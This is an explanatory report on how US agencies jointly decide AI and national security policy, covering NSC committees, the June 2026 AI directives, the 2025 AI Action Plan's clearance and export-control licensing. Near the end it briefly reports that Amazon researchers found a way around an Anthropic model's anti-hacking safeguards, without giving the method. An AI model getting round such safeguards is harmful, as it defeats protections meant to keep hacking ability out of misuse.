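# Why US AI policy practitioners need to understand the national security interagency process

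## How US agencies reach a joint decision on AI

The interagency process is how US federal agencies with a stake in a policy comment on it, negotiate over it and agree to it before the government adopts it. Most federal decisions on artificial intelligence (AI) and national security pass through some version of this process, so an AI proposal usually needs the consent of several agencies. Former officials and career guides warn that people who do not know who must agree, and in what order, tend to fail.

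No agency can decide alone, because each holds only part of the necessary power. Suppose the government wants to test the most capable AI models for hacking ability before companies release them. Many of its experts in this work are at the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agency. The Commerce Department already has voluntary agreements with the AI companies. The Department of Homeland Security defends the civilian government's networks, and the Treasury oversees the security of the banking system. None of these departments can give orders to the others. The president can, but he usually leaves their legal powers as Congress assigned them. Both of the AI directives that President Trump signed in June 2026 contain a clause preserving the legal authority of each department and its head.

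US officials call an agency's stake in an issue its *equities*. An agency with equities has a claim to be heard, but not always a veto. *Clearance* is an agency's consent to a document or decision, so "State has cleared the draft" means that the State Department accepts the text. (A security clearance is different. It is permission to see classified information.) Presidents commonly tell one agency to act "in coordination with" some agencies and "in consultation with" others. Officials generally read the first phrase as the stronger duty, closer to getting agreement, and the second as a duty to ask for the other agencies' views. Neither of the June 2026 directives defines these phrases.

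### The committee ladder

Congress created the National Security Council (NSC) in the National Security Act of 1947. According to the Belfer Center's April 2025 explainer, *The U.S. National Security Council (NSC)*, earlier presidents had coordinated diplomacy and military affairs through informal arrangements that proved inadequate after 1945. By law the council includes the vice president and the secretaries of state, defense, energy and the treasury. Its first function is to advise the president on integrating domestic, foreign and military policy. It does not run military or intelligence operations. "The NSC" can also mean the White House staff who run the process, many of them career officials on loan from the agencies. The law caps the policy staff at 200.

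Each new president sets out the committees below the National Security Council in a memorandum. The White House issued Trump's, NSPM-1, on 20 January 2025 under the title *Organization of the National Security Council and Subcommittees*. It appears to remain in force in December 2026. The basic model has changed little since George H. W. Bush's presidency.

An issue normally starts in a Policy Coordination Committee, one of many that each cover a region or topic. A member of the NSC staff chairs the committee, and assistant secretaries attend for their agencies. Groups of more junior officials often study the issue first. The committee works from a question or an instruction from above, along with the agencies' positions, and produces a set of options with analysis.

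Those options go to the Deputies Committee. The principal deputy national security adviser chairs it, and the second-ranking officials of State, Treasury, Defense, Justice and Energy attend. Intelligence and military representatives take part without a vote. The deputies check that an issue is ready for decision, decide what they can, and monitor whether agencies are carrying out earlier decisions. NSPM-1 contains no voting rule for either of these lower levels. In practice, the chair sends unresolved issues to the next level up.

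The Principals Committee, where cabinet members meet under the national security adviser, reaches consensus when every voting member present either votes for the same option or formally abstains. If it doesn't reach consensus and at least one voting member formally objects, the dispute goes to the full council, chaired by the president. Members also vote separately on whether the matter needs to go to the president, and one dissent on that point is enough to send it there. A single cabinet secretary can therefore force a question to the president, but only by objecting on the record, because an abstention doesn't block consensus.

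The written record matters almost as much as the vote. After a meeting of deputies or principals, the NSC's executive secretary circulates a summary of conclusions, which lists the conclusions, decisions, unresolved points and tasks for each agency. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into the Next National Security Council*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies this summary and the decision memo as the records of the main interagency debates. A voting member who thinks the summary is wrong normally has three business days to object in writing. If the objection fails, the last appeal is to the White House chief of staff.

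NSPM-1 leaves the Commerce Department off every list of members and regular attendees. Commerce runs export controls and has a centre for testing AI models, but it attends meetings only when the chair invites it. This is probably the most important fact about the formal structure for anyone working on AI, because having a stake in an issue gives an agency little influence if it isn't invited to the meeting.

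The law firm Akin Gump's *President Trump Changes National Security Council to Align with New Priorities* advised clients to concentrate on assistant and deputy secretaries, who might now make more of the decisions, and to get their issues into the briefing papers that senior officials read. This advice is sensible if the process works as written. DeJonge Schulman's *President Trump's National Security Council* (2017) cautioned that it often does not, because memoranda of this kind had served as guidelines on who would typically attend meetings, and real deliberation had differed from them under several presidents.

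### What each agency controls

The NSC staff's power comes from convening meetings. They chair the working-level meetings, choose whom to invite and keep the record, but they have no procurement budget and issue no licences.

The Defense Department, which the administration has called the Department of War since 2025, is a dominant buyer of military technology and funds a great deal of AI research. It writes the rules for AI in its own operations, including Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, and it also houses the NSA. The State Department deals with allies, international summits and standards bodies, and it runs Pax Silica, a coalition of countries that aims to secure the AI supply chain.

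Commerce acts on AI through two bodies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers export controls on goods and technology with civilian and military uses, and in June 2026 Commerce extended those controls to a frontier AI model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the department's standards agency, evaluates models for dangerous capabilities under voluntary agreements with their developers.

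The Energy Department's national laboratories have some of the world's most powerful supercomputers and the classified facilities of the nuclear weapons programme. *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a June 2026 survey by Horizon, which places technical experts in federal offices, describes the laboratories as a plausible home for model testing if CAISI loses that role. Treasury has traditionally focused on the financial sector. In the White House, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) oversees spending and issues guidance on how civilian agencies use AI, while the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the president but has little formal power.

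### How practice has departed from the chart

On 1 May 2025 Trump replaced his national security adviser, Mike Waltz, with Secretary of State Marco Rubio on an interim basis, according to MPR News' *Trump names Secretary of State Rubio as acting national security adviser* (2025). Three weeks later Trump and Rubio cut the NSC staff and moved many of its powers to State and Defense. One White House official told reporters for Axios' *Scoop* (2025) that working issues up from the bottom through committees "doesn't work" and was going away. Another offered Syria as the model, where Trump announced that he wanted sanctions lifted and the secretaries then told their deputies to lift them.

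Press accounts of the size of the cut do not agree:

- Axios reported a reduction to about half of 350 staff.
- Slattery and Holland (2025), in *White House National Security Council slashes staff in dramatic restructuring, sources say*, a Reuters story, cited four sources who expected about 50 people to remain. They put the staff before the firings at well under half of President Biden's total of more than 300.
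- Atwood, Maher and Marquardt, in *More than 100 National Security Council staffers put on administrative leave*, reported the figure in their title for CNN.
- A source told NPR, in a story that OPB (2025) carried, that the staff would end up about as large as at the close of Trump's first term.

The Reuters and CNN figures are consistent, since subtracting about 100 from a staff of somewhat under 150 leaves roughly 50. The 350 in the Axios story looks more like the Biden-era total. *Trump Administration Restaffs National Security Council After Cutting Its Size* (Sullivan, Lai and Drozdiak, 2025) reports that the White House was hiring for the NSC again later in 2025.

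One official who defended the change told Axios that a hierarchy of committees is useful when cabinet members are fighting each other, but that Trump's secretaries know and like each other. Supporters of the older system replied that it is meant to produce policy debate as well as keep peace between departments. Under Biden, however, some State and Defense officials complained privately that the NSC had too much say under the older system.

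Rubio's double role as secretary of state and national security adviser raises a further difficulty. Under NSPM-1, the national security adviser chairs the Principals Committee and controls its agenda, and his staff must present every department's views to the president fairly. When State and Defense disagree, Rubio oversees this process while also running one of the two departments. Trump made the arrangement permanent on 22 September 2026, according to *Marco Rubio Appointed as Trump's Permanent National Security Advisor* (Martinez, 2026), which relied on Fox News. Only Henry Kissinger had previously held both posts at once.

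The NSC may be regaining a little influence, and if so, it will be more clearly under Rubio's control. In June 2026 Reuters reported that most NSC staff had been left out of key decisions since Rubio took over (Geo News ran the story as *White House to replace National Security Council's Europe chief amid broader shake-up*, 2026). But Rubio had just moved Michael Needham, one of his closest aides, from State to be a deputy national security adviser, and the reporters thought the NSC could regain some of its influence.

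### Who received which task in June 2026

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Three days later, the White House issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI in the military and intelligence agencies and replaced a Biden memorandum on the subject.

The order did not move up through the interagency process in the usual way. According to Horizon, the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office with a few dozen staff, reportedly led much of the drafting, and the NSC's own cyber staff was not central to it. Lennett (2026) recounts in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House was ready to sign a nearly identical text in late May and had invited AI executives to the ceremony, but abruptly postponed it. David Sacks, Trump's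 former AI adviser, had reportedly intervened.

In *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the lobbying firm BGR compared the May draft with the signed order and found two notable changes. The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a new model before the developer shared it with other trusted partners. Some in industry had pressed for 14 days, and the signed order allows 30. The White House also added the secretary of commerce to the officials the lead agencies must consult. Deputies' meetings exist to settle questions like these, which were apparently still open when the invitations went out. This weakens the claim that a friendly cabinet does not need such meetings.

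| Body | Executive Order 14409 | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Leads a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities; co-leads model testing and the voluntary framework for developers | Helps with the joint AI security strategy |
| NSA | Co-leads testing and the framework; its director decides which models count as "covered frontier models" | Works with companies to secure their models; co-leads the security strategy |
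| Defense (apart from the NSA) | Strengthens its own cyber defences | Updates Directive 3000.09; speeds up purchases of models from several vendors |
| Homeland Security | Issues binding cyber directives to civilian agencies; co-leads testing and the framework | Helps with the security strategy and a reserve of outside AI experts |
| Energy | No task | Co-leads data and model exchanges; applies AI to national security missions |
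| State | No task | Writes a strategy for engaging allies on foreign AI threats |
| Commerce | Consulted on testing and the framework | No task |
| National security adviser | Consulted on the civilian cyber directives | Reviews the security strategy; consulted on the expert reserve; receives reports of contract waivers |
| OSTP director | Consulted on testing and the framework | Co-leads a plan for computing resources; has a part in six other tasks |
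| OMB | Looks for grant money for AI vulnerability detection | Co-leads the computing plan and the rules for AI on national security systems |

Treasury's prominence is surprising because it had a small part in AI policy until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called in the heads of the largest banks the same day and became one of the most active officials on AI policy. The NSA's larger role is more contentious. OpenAI and others argued that a civilian agency should evaluate models, and CAISI was the obvious candidate.

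Horizon's conclusion that the order gave the NSC no role is very nearly right. The order mentions the national security adviser only once, as someone to consult on cyber directives for civilian agencies. In NSPM-11, he has a part in three tasks and leads none, while the OSTP director has a part in seven. These assignments are the best available evidence that AI work has moved from the NSC staff towards OSTP since 2025, but the evidence is indirect because we can't tell from them who does the daily work.

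Agencies now rely on fewer committees, but a joint decision can still involve many officials. The joint AI security strategy, for example, is due within 120 days of NSPM-11, or by 3 October 2026. The director of national intelligence, the secretary of defense and the NSA director write it. They must coordinate with Homeland Security, Energy and Treasury, then submit it to the OSTP director, the OMB director, the national cyber director and the national security adviser for review before publication. The strategy therefore involves ten officials, and neither directive assigns any of this work to a Policy Coordination, Deputies or Principals Committee. Both directives do include an older interagency forum, the Committee on National Security Systems. It dates from 1990, according to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security EO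 One Pager* (2026), and deals with the security of military and intelligence computer systems.

An agency assigned a task may also lack the staff to do it. When the order came out, the Homeland Security agency responsible for the cyber directives and some of the model testing had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director.

The White House finished the voluntary framework for developers in August 2026 but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders could not tell about it, starting with which models it covers.

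## Getting a policy document cleared: the 2025 AI Action Plan

The White House released the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's national AI strategy, on 23 July 2025. It makes more than 90 recommendations for federal agencies. Dean Ball held the pen at OSTP, meaning he controlled the draft and so decided which agency comments went in. Within weeks of leaving government, he described the work in a long interview, Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, and in an essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional.

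Both accounts are Ball's own testimony about work he is proud of, and neither includes the agencies' side. In a later Statecraft interview, his former boss, OSTP director Michael Kratsios, supported the outline but said little about how agencies gave their consent. Ball gave both accounts before he took his current job at OpenAI. He became its Head of Strategic Futures in July 2026, according to FAI's *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026), and his work includes shaping the company's positions on AI policy, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026).

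### From the president's order to a draft

On 23 January 2025 Trump signed an executive order that gave his science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto, and his national security adviser 180 days to submit an action plan. The order (Federal Register, 2025) required them to work "in coordination with" the economic and domestic policy advisers, the OMB director, and the heads of any agencies that the science and national security advisers "deem relevant". Those two advisers could therefore decide which agencies had to be consulted.

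Kratsios recalled in CSIS's *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025) that officials had debated whether to write another AI strategy and had chosen a list of actions instead. This choice probably made clearance harder. An agency can agree to a vague strategy without committing to specific work, but most of the plan's recommendations are specific tasks, many of them assigned to named agencies. Ball wanted two to six actions under each objective, all possible with agencies' existing legal powers and funding.

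OSTP also asked the public for ideas and received a little over 10,000 comments. Ball found a small share of them extremely useful, such as detailed proposals on electricity for data centres. He had done most of his own research before he joined the White House, and he wrote the first draft in roughly his first two weeks. He estimates that the text was about 75% like the final version by late April. He then spent about two and a half months working with agencies, and he calls the writing by far the easiest part of the job.

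### The steps in order

The first step is to find every agency with a stake in the document, which Ball says is harder than it sounds. A White House drafter may not know that the State Department already runs a programme like the one he is proposing, or that another department would have to carry it out.

The drafter then needs a counterpart in each agency who can get things done and is willing to help. Ball advises learning what that person, their team and their agency want, and where those aims conflict with other agencies' aims. A former official had told him to visit the agencies he would work with most, and he found this enormously useful. Some visits were about wording, and on others he explained the reasons for a proposal so that the agency's leaders would support it.

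The next step is private negotiation, which Ball calls "pre-baking". He tried to settle every major point before the interagency meeting, so that the meeting would confirm what the agencies had already agreed and leave time to discuss implementation. His first meeting was, by his own account, a disaster, and a more experienced West Wing colleague rescued it. After his fourth, a veteran staffer congratulated him on how he had run it.

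Agencies also send comments on the text. Many improve it, but some contradict what another agency wants, and the person drafting the document then decides between them. This gives the drafter real but limited power, because an agency that dislikes the result can still refuse to clear it.

The last step is to get every clearance before the deadline. The 180 days ended on 22 July, and the White House released the plan the next day.

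### Splitting the plan into parallel reviews

The plan has three broad parts, each with roughly a dozen objectives, and each objective has a short explanation followed by a list of recommended actions. Ball sent each agency only the objectives in which it had equities, whether or not the text named that agency. He describes the result as 20, or maybe 40, interagency processes running in parallel.

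One rule made the split less strict. Ball sent an agency every action under an objective if the agency appeared in any of them. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), part of an online collection of AI laws and policies, lists four actions under the objective "Enable AI Adoption". The Energy Department appears only in the last, on collecting intelligence about foreign AI projects. Under Ball's rule, Energy would also have seen the other three, on regulatory test programmes for companies, national standards, and comparing the American military's use of AI with that of its rivals. The Commerce Department appears so often that it received nearly the whole plan.

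White House offices got the full text about a month before release and could comment on all of it. The agencies got it only at the last minute, and even then Ball asked them to clear only their own passages.

Ball had two main reasons for not having the entire government comment on everything. He expected a long process in which officials could hold up passages they had no stake in, and a White House drafter would not know which of their objections to take seriously. Wide circulation would also have made leaks more likely. To prepare for the objections he would get anyway, he used AI models to simulate how agencies might respond, and revised some passages before sending them out.

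The method also had risks. It depended on Ball's own list of who had equities, and an agency he had overlooked would have found out too late to change much. Agencies also couldn't check their passages against the rest of the plan, so Ball and the White House offices had to spot any contradictions. Ball says that no agency's leaders called the West Wing in surprise after the release. If so, the visits and private talks achieved much of what a full review would have.

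### Executive orders need a fuller process

Ball could design his own process because the plan only makes recommendations. He calls it a "should" document with no "shalls". The three executive orders Trump signed at the launch do bind agencies. *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, lists their subjects as faster permits for data centres, exports of American AI, and alleged ideological bias in the AI models the government buys.

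OSTP ran an interagency process for each of these orders. In Ball's description of this kind of work, the drafter shares the draft with all the agencies that would have to carry it out and works out with them what it should say. Lawyers also review it. He says the process was still quicker than under Biden, partly because the orders were short.

An agency has more reason to fight over an order than over the plan, because it will have to do what the order requires. The export order gave the secretary of commerce 90 days to set up a programme, in consultation with the secretary of state and the OSTP director. Agencies have no such duty to carry out the plan's recommendations, and Ball says that implementing the plan was always going to be harder than writing it. One of the hardest actions he cites is the one on foreign AI projects, which depends on the intelligence agencies. He had barely worked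 with those agencies, and he thought OSTP needed people they already trusted.

Tom Kalil, who according to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours spent 16 years in the Clinton and Obama administrations, has seen many cleared documents produce no results. In Statecraft's *Three Principles for Running a White House Office*, he describes officials who hold workshops, draft a report on gaps in federal research, get it through interagency clearance and put it online. He says the report may have some value, but that having a report doesn't solve the problem. He told his staff at OSTP to work out at the start what should happen at the end.

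The Action Plan at least partly avoided this fate because the three orders turned some of its recommendations into duties on the day of its release. In his last two or three weeks at the White House, Ball also noticed that more officials had begun asking for OSTP's view and agencies had begun citing the plan to support their own related work.

### Influence without formal power

OSTP had perhaps 25 or 30 staff when Ball left, compared with the 150 or so that former employees say it had under Biden. It had no programme budget, and other agencies didn't need its approval for anything. Ball says it has traditionally been the "little brother" of the NSC. When Statecraft put this description to Kratsios, he suggested there was a slight misunderstanding, because no White House office has a budget to do much and all of them exist to advise the president and convene agencies. His point about budgets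 doesn't really answer Ball, who was also referring to the NSC's larger staff and the number of policy processes it led.

The cut to the NSC in May 2025 gave Ball responsibility for almost everything related to AI. He thinks the cut made OSTP stronger inside the White House but perhaps weaker against the departments. Even a cabinet secretary finds it hard to resist the president's senior advisers when they all agree, and without the NSC there were fewer advisers to join forces.

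With so little formal power, an OSTP official has to make other people want to cooperate. Job titles mattered less than Ball had expected, at least below the most senior rank. Officials wanted people in meetings who could say something useful about AI at short notice.

Kalil summarized his method in a few rules, which his deputy kept on a whiteboard. One is to find out who owns the paper. Policy takes effect through documents such as orders, budgets and calls for research proposals, so Kalil would ask which document had to change and who was editing it. People used to ask him how he got a line into the president's State of the Union address. He had talked to the speechwriter, but the hard part was building that relationship beforehand.

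Another rule is to make it easy for people to do what you want. If an agency had no expert to work on one of Kalil's initiatives, he asked whether it had money to hire one. If not, he asked whether it would give a desk and a phone to someone it did not have to pay. When he needed his own director to write to a cabinet secretary, he drafted the email.

Kalil's third rule is that people never follow up. An official would leave a White House meeting, run into an obstacle and tell nobody, while the White House assumed the work was going well. An agency that heard from the White House only once might also decide the matter wasn't a priority. Kalil therefore ended meetings by agreeing on the next step, and followed up if he heard nothing.

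These methods work better with support from senior leaders. OSTP had a mandate from the president to write the plan, and the president, the vice president and five cabinet secretaries all spoke at its launch. When a project is blocked, Ball advises trying to resolve the problem directly with the agency first, and going to the White House chief of staff only if that fails.

Deadlines help for a similar reason. In Ball's experience, agencies carry out the provisions of an executive order that have deadlines. An event where the president will speak works even better, because nobody wants to be responsible for something that isn't ready. He suggested that a planned visit by the secretary of defense could set the deadline for a new military drone testing site.

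### How the process goes wrong

Agencies also asked Ball to clear their documents. He received memos that gave him two hours to clear a recommendation and left out the background he needed to judge it. In the interview he blames the "deep state", meaning career officials who do as they like whatever the president wants. His essay gives a more ordinary example, in which OSTP has two hours to clear remarks that a State Department official will give in Indonesia the next day. Haste is enough to explain that request. By the end of his first month, Ball had at most five minutes for this kind of question, so his consent cannot have meant much, whatever the motive of the people asking.

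Ball had the most difficulty with agencies that routed all communication with the White House through their top offices. A drafter then hears from the specialists only through the leadership. Santi Ruiz, who interviewed Ball for Statecraft, raised press reports that the secretary of commerce was personally approving every contract above $100,000, with more than 200 contracts waiting at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration alone. Ball agreed that this was a danger of running government through cabinet secretaries. He added that a secretary who insists on seeing everything gives his deputies a reason to do the same, which creates a series of bottlenecks.

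Officials can also use classification to keep people out. If they classify a policy process as top secret, every participant needs the right security clearance and the meetings must take place in a secure room. Ball wasn't sure that the National Science Foundation had such a room. An agency with equities and expertise in an AI question can therefore be unable to attend, and the secrecy may have little to do with protecting the information.

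A different complaint is that the search for consensus gives each agency an effective veto. The Federation of American Scientists' *The National Security Council's Decision-Making Process*, written in early 2025 by Jim Thompson, a former director on the Obama and Biden NSC staffs, argues that options quietly disappear if they threaten the Defense Department's budget or would upset the State Department's diplomacy. Each level of committee narrows the choice further, until the president sees small variations on existing policy. Thompson would require NSC staff to send the president several distinct options even when agencies disagree, and would let them develop their own.

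The formal rules do not give agencies this veto, since an objection in the Principals Committee can send a dispute up to the president. Thompson argues that officials drop options earlier to avoid the fight. That is plausible, and he had seen the process from inside, but he names no decision that went wrong this way. Ball's method gave agencies fewer chances to block each other's proposals, because each cleared only its own passages and he settled the conflicts. His method would be harder to use for a binding order.

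Ball defends the interagency process despite his complaints. On the day the plan was released, he wrote in *America's AI Action Plan*, on Hyperdimensional, that criticism of the process was "misplaced" and that the plan would have been far weaker without the agencies' comments. He told Statecraft much the same after he had left his post, when he had less reason to praise his colleagues, calling the process good and necessary. He argues that agencies know things the drafter doesn't, including who already does the work and whether a proposal is feasible. He doesn't give an example of a passage that an agency corrected.

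The process left one error in the plan. The plan directs the Commerce Department's standards agency to delete references to misinformation from its guidance on managing AI risks, but CSET pointed out that the guidance doesn't specifically mention misinformation. Commerce had seen nearly the whole plan, so either nobody there raised the point, or someone did and the White House kept the wording anyway.

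## Getting an export control decided: chips, licences and AI models

An export control forbids companies to send a product or technology abroad without the government's permission. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department this power, and its bureau BIS applies the law through the Export Administration Regulations. How many agencies must agree depends on the type of decision:

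- A general rule sets out which products need an export licence and for which destinations. BIS issues it, but on a major rule the White House and other departments help settle the policy.
- A licence lets one company make a particular sale. State, Defense and Energy can review any application, and can appeal if they dislike the result.
- An order to one company adds a requirement that the general rules don't contain. BIS can impose one with an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling the company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. No other department has to sign it.

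BIS also keeps the Entity List, a trade blacklist of companies and other organizations. An interagency committee votes on each proposed addition within 30 days, and a department that is outvoted can appeal as far as the president, according to the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile.

### How agencies review a licence application

President Clinton set up the present system of licence review in December 1995 with Executive Order 12981, *Administration of Export Controls* (1995), which three later orders amended. The Bureau of Industry and Security's current regulation, *Part 750*, follows the same steps and allows 90 days in total.

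BIS first checks the application, then decides it alone or refers it to the other departments. Each reviewing department recommends approval, approval with conditions, or denial. A department that recommends denial must give its reasons and cite both the law and the regulation that support them. A department that misses the 30-day deadline counts as having no objection.

| Step | Who decides, and how | Days allowed | Latest day |
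|---|---|---|---|
| First check and referral | BIS | 9 | 9 |
| Review by departments | Each makes its own recommendation | 30 | 39 |
| Operating Committee | The chair, whom the secretary of commerce appoints, decides alone | 14 | 53 |
| Appeal | Any department that disagrees | 5 | 58 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Majority vote, at assistant secretary level | 11 | 69 |
| Appeal | The head of a department that lost the vote | 5 | 74 |
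| Export Administration Review Board | Majority vote of cabinet secretaries | 11 | 85 |
| Appeal to the president | The head of a department that lost the vote | 5 | 90 |

Commerce, State, Defense and Energy have votes on both the Advisory Committee and the Review Board. (The 1995 order also gave a vote to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which closed in 1999.) Military and intelligence representatives take part without a vote.

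Suppose an American company applies to sell 20,000 AI chips to a data-centre operator in the Gulf. BIS refers the application on day 9. By day 39, State recommends approval because the sale supports a diplomatic agreement, and Energy has no objection. Defense recommends denial because it expects Chinese companies to rent the chips remotely. The Operating Committee takes up the case, and the applicant may argue for the sale in person. On day 53 the chair approves it, on condition that the buyer reports who its customers are.

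Defense has until day 58 to appeal, and a Senate-confirmed official must sign the appeal. The Advisory Committee votes three to one for the sale on day 69. Any further appeal must come from the secretary of defense, in writing, by day 74. The Review Board also votes three to one for the sale on day 85, and the secretary then has until day 90 to appeal in writing to the president. The rules set no deadline for the president.

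Defense can therefore lose every vote and still take the case to the president. But each appeal needs a more senior official's signature, and a secretary of defense will not want to spend much time on one shipment. Defense's licensing staff would probably do better to ask for strict conditions by day 39, while a single Commerce official still makes the decision and has a reason to avoid an appeal.

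If Energy had sided with Defense, the vote would have been two to two. Part 750 has no rule for a tie, but under the Entity List procedure, a case goes up a level when no majority forms by the deadline.

An application can take much longer than 90 days because the count stops while the company answers questions, officials check the buyer, and State asks a foreign government for assurances about how the buyer will use the goods. If BIS decides to deny the licence, the company has 20 days to respond before the denial can become final.

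Commerce has far more influence in this system than in the National Security Council, whose meetings it attends only by invitation. Commerce chairs all three licensing bodies, and NSC staff have no seat on any of them.

### How the 2022 chip controls became a rule

General rules do not follow the 90-day timetable. The Biden administration took most of two years to prepare its controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, which BIS published on 7 October 2022. The Wire China reconstructed the process in 2025 from interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, many of them anonymous.

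The idea came from outside government. Tarun Chhabra, Ben Buchanan and Saif Khan had written at CSET about using America's position in the chip supply chain to hold back China's AI industry, and a congressional commission recommended similar controls in 2021. By then, several people behind both projects had joined the White House, mostly on the NSC staff. They had instructions as early as the presidential transition to work on controls for chipmaking equipment, and they later extended the plan to the chips themselves.

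Chhabra became a chief architect of the policy, and former officials credit him with securing the cooperation of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, he said the aim for chipmaking was to keep the allies' advantage for as long as China could not make the technology itself. Buchanan wanted the most aggressive controls available. President Biden urged the team to keep them narrow, and national security adviser Jake Sullivan had to weigh the controls against other concerns.

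Buchanan calls the interagency work a "slog" in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview from late 2025. At one meeting, a colleague told Buchanan he had worked out the theory, but everyone else was dealing with practice. He accepts that there should be obstacles, because the government was about to cut off the world's most populous country from an important technology, at the expense of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

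Alan Estevez, who ran BIS at the time, told The Wire China in a 2026 interview that before any major control, officials asked what it was meant to achieve, whether it was likely to succeed, whether BIS could enforce it, how it would affect industry, whether it needed allies, and how the other side might retaliate. Answering several of these questions takes knowledge from outside Commerce. For example, Estevez says the intelligence agencies assessed possible retaliation.

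Biden approved the controls by early 2022, but the rule was still months away. US talks to persuade Japan and the Netherlands to adopt similar restrictions were slow. Meanwhile, Nvidia was about to begin full production of its H100 chip. In August, after China answered House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan with large military exercises, US officials privately told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H100 and the older A100 to China. The restrictions on Nvidia and its competitor AMD became public on 1 September, according to CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, and caused confusion until the full rule explained them five weeks later.

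*The United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase* (2023) records that BIS published an interim final rule. This type of rule can take effect before the agency has considered public comments. The rule covered advanced chips and the equipment to make them, and set a presumption that licensing officials would deny applications for China. It also covered AI chips made abroad with American technology. It did not extend the same blanket ban to foreign chipmaking equipment, a step Buchanan identifies as the more aggressive option. In January 2023, Japan and the Netherlands agreed to follow the American lead.

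Nvidia soon designed two chips for China, the A800 and H800, that the rule did not cover. Buchanan says that, in hindsight, he would have used in 2022 the technical measure that BIS adopted a year later. He says he would also have restricted high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, sooner.

Commerce's disagreement with the rest of the government is clearer in the 2023 revision than in the original rule. Officials argued for months about how powerful a chip Nvidia could sell to China. According to one person who spoke to The Wire China, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo proposed allowing a chip roughly equal to the A800, and the other three departments and the White House rejected this. Although BIS drafted the rule, Commerce could not prevail when everyone else objected. Raimondo supported other parts of the revision that made the controls stricter.

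Most of the people who describe this process helped run it, so they have a reason to present it favourably. Even by their account, nearly two years of work produced a rule that needed major revisions within 12 months.

### Reversals and delays since 2025

In its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which set conditions for selling AI chips to much of the world. Countries that reached an agreement with the United States could buy large numbers of chips through US-vetted companies if the data centres met security standards. Nvidia and Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, both attacked the rule.

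In May 2025 Commerce announced it would rescind the rule, and many accounts say it did. Estevez says Commerce only stopped enforcing the rule, which is "still on the books". The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) likewise describes a policy of non-enforcement. The administration has since made separate agreements with countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. A company planning sales elsewhere must therefore judge how long the government will go without enforcing a rule it has not formally repealed.

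Policy on individual chips changed even faster. In 2025 the Trump administration banned sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, which the Biden rules had permitted. It reversed the ban that summer in exchange for 15% of the revenue, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, appealed directly to Trump. By late August, BIS had approved licences for some Chinese customers, but the government had not put the 15% arrangement into a regulation, and Nvidia said it could ship some chips without paying. Trump later allowed sales of the H200, which Estevez describes as several times better than the limit his bureau had set.

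The administration also used controls in trade talks. In May 2025 it restricted exports of chip-design software to China in response to Chinese limits on rare earths, and lifted the restrictions in July when Beijing agreed to resume some sales. The Wire China reports that officials drafted the software controls without BIS staff.

Several officials who had worked in the administration said it had made slow progress on longer-term policy because it had lost experienced people. The White House closed the NSC's technology directorate, which had designed much of the Biden policy. State closed its office for emerging technology in July 2025. BIS lost at least 30% of its export policy and licensing staff, and by that autumn tens of thousands of licence applications were stuck.

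The 90-day limit did not prevent this backlog because nothing happens automatically when Commerce itself is late. If a reviewing department such as Defense misses its deadline, the application moves on without it. But no other department can move an application forward when BIS doesn't process it, and under the terms of the 1995 order, companies cannot enforce the order in court.

The staff losses probably explain the backlog better than they explain the reversals. Trump wanted a trade agreement with China and treated export controls as leverage. A former official who served under both Trump and Biden told The Wire China not to expect much action on export controls until the president had most of what he wanted on trade. A fully staffed NSC could have warned him about the H20 and H200 but had no power to overrule him.

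Activity stayed low into 2026. By mid-July, BIS had not added anyone to the Entity List since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, according to CSIS figures reported by S&P Global (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". At the time, he was asking for $301 million for enforcement, up from $122 million.

### The order that took two AI models offline

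In June 2026 Commerce used an is-informed letter to restrict access to two Anthropic AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June with safeguards intended to block its hacking abilities, and had limited Mythos 5 to selected organizations.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), published in Fortune, reconstructs the events from interviews with more than half a dozen people involved. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around Fable's safeguards and told the company. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call with White House officials about something else. They referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was already leading the government's response to Mythos.

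The next day, officials told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the models, and Commerce gave it 90 minutes. The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived just after 5 p.m. It required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even one who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

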